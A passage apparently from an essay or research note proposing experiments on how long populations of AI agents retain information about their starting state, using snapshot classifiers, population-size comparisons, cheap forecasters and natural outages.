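One could start 100 copies of a population with a valuable contract held by agent 1, and another 100 with the same contract held by agent 2. Each day, a classifier trained on other runs would predict from a snapshot of each copy which agent started with the contract. An accuracy of 75% would mean that the snapshot still contains at least 0.19 bits of information about the start, out of a possible 1 bit. With 200 snapshots, an accuracy between about 43% and 57% would be consistent with chance. A single pair of runs would not be enough, because sampling makes runs diverge even when they start the same way.

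The experimenters should apply the test separately to each quantity they care about, such as the average price or the share of tasks completed, because a log file may preserve the starting state forever without affecting prices. Repeating the experiment without shared files would show how much of the system's memory of that state depends on them.

Population size also matters. The theory of noisy automata suggests what to look for, although nobody has proved that it applies to AI agents. If noise erases information faster than the agents repair it, larger populations should remember only slightly longer. For example, memory might last 30 days with 10 agents, 33 with 20 and 36 with 40. If repair works as well as it does in Toom's rule, memory could instead last 30, 300 and 30,000 days for the same populations.

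A different experiment would test for shortcuts. Forecasters would estimate the probability of each outcome using 1% of the computing power needed for a full run. If their estimates matched the frequencies in 1,000 full runs across many new populations, those outcomes would be predictable without simulating every step. If the estimates didn't match, that would not prove irreducibility, because a better method might still exist.

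The memory test has a similar limitation. A classifier can show that information has survived but not that it has disappeared. If the agents had encrypted their records, a snapshot could contain the whole starting state and still look random to the classifier.

Nobody can rerun the real ecosystem, and small populations may not behave like large ones, but accidents sometimes allow a rough comparison. If a failure shut down agents in one region for a day but not in a similar one, researchers could measure how long prices or workloads in the two regions stayed further apart than before the failure.
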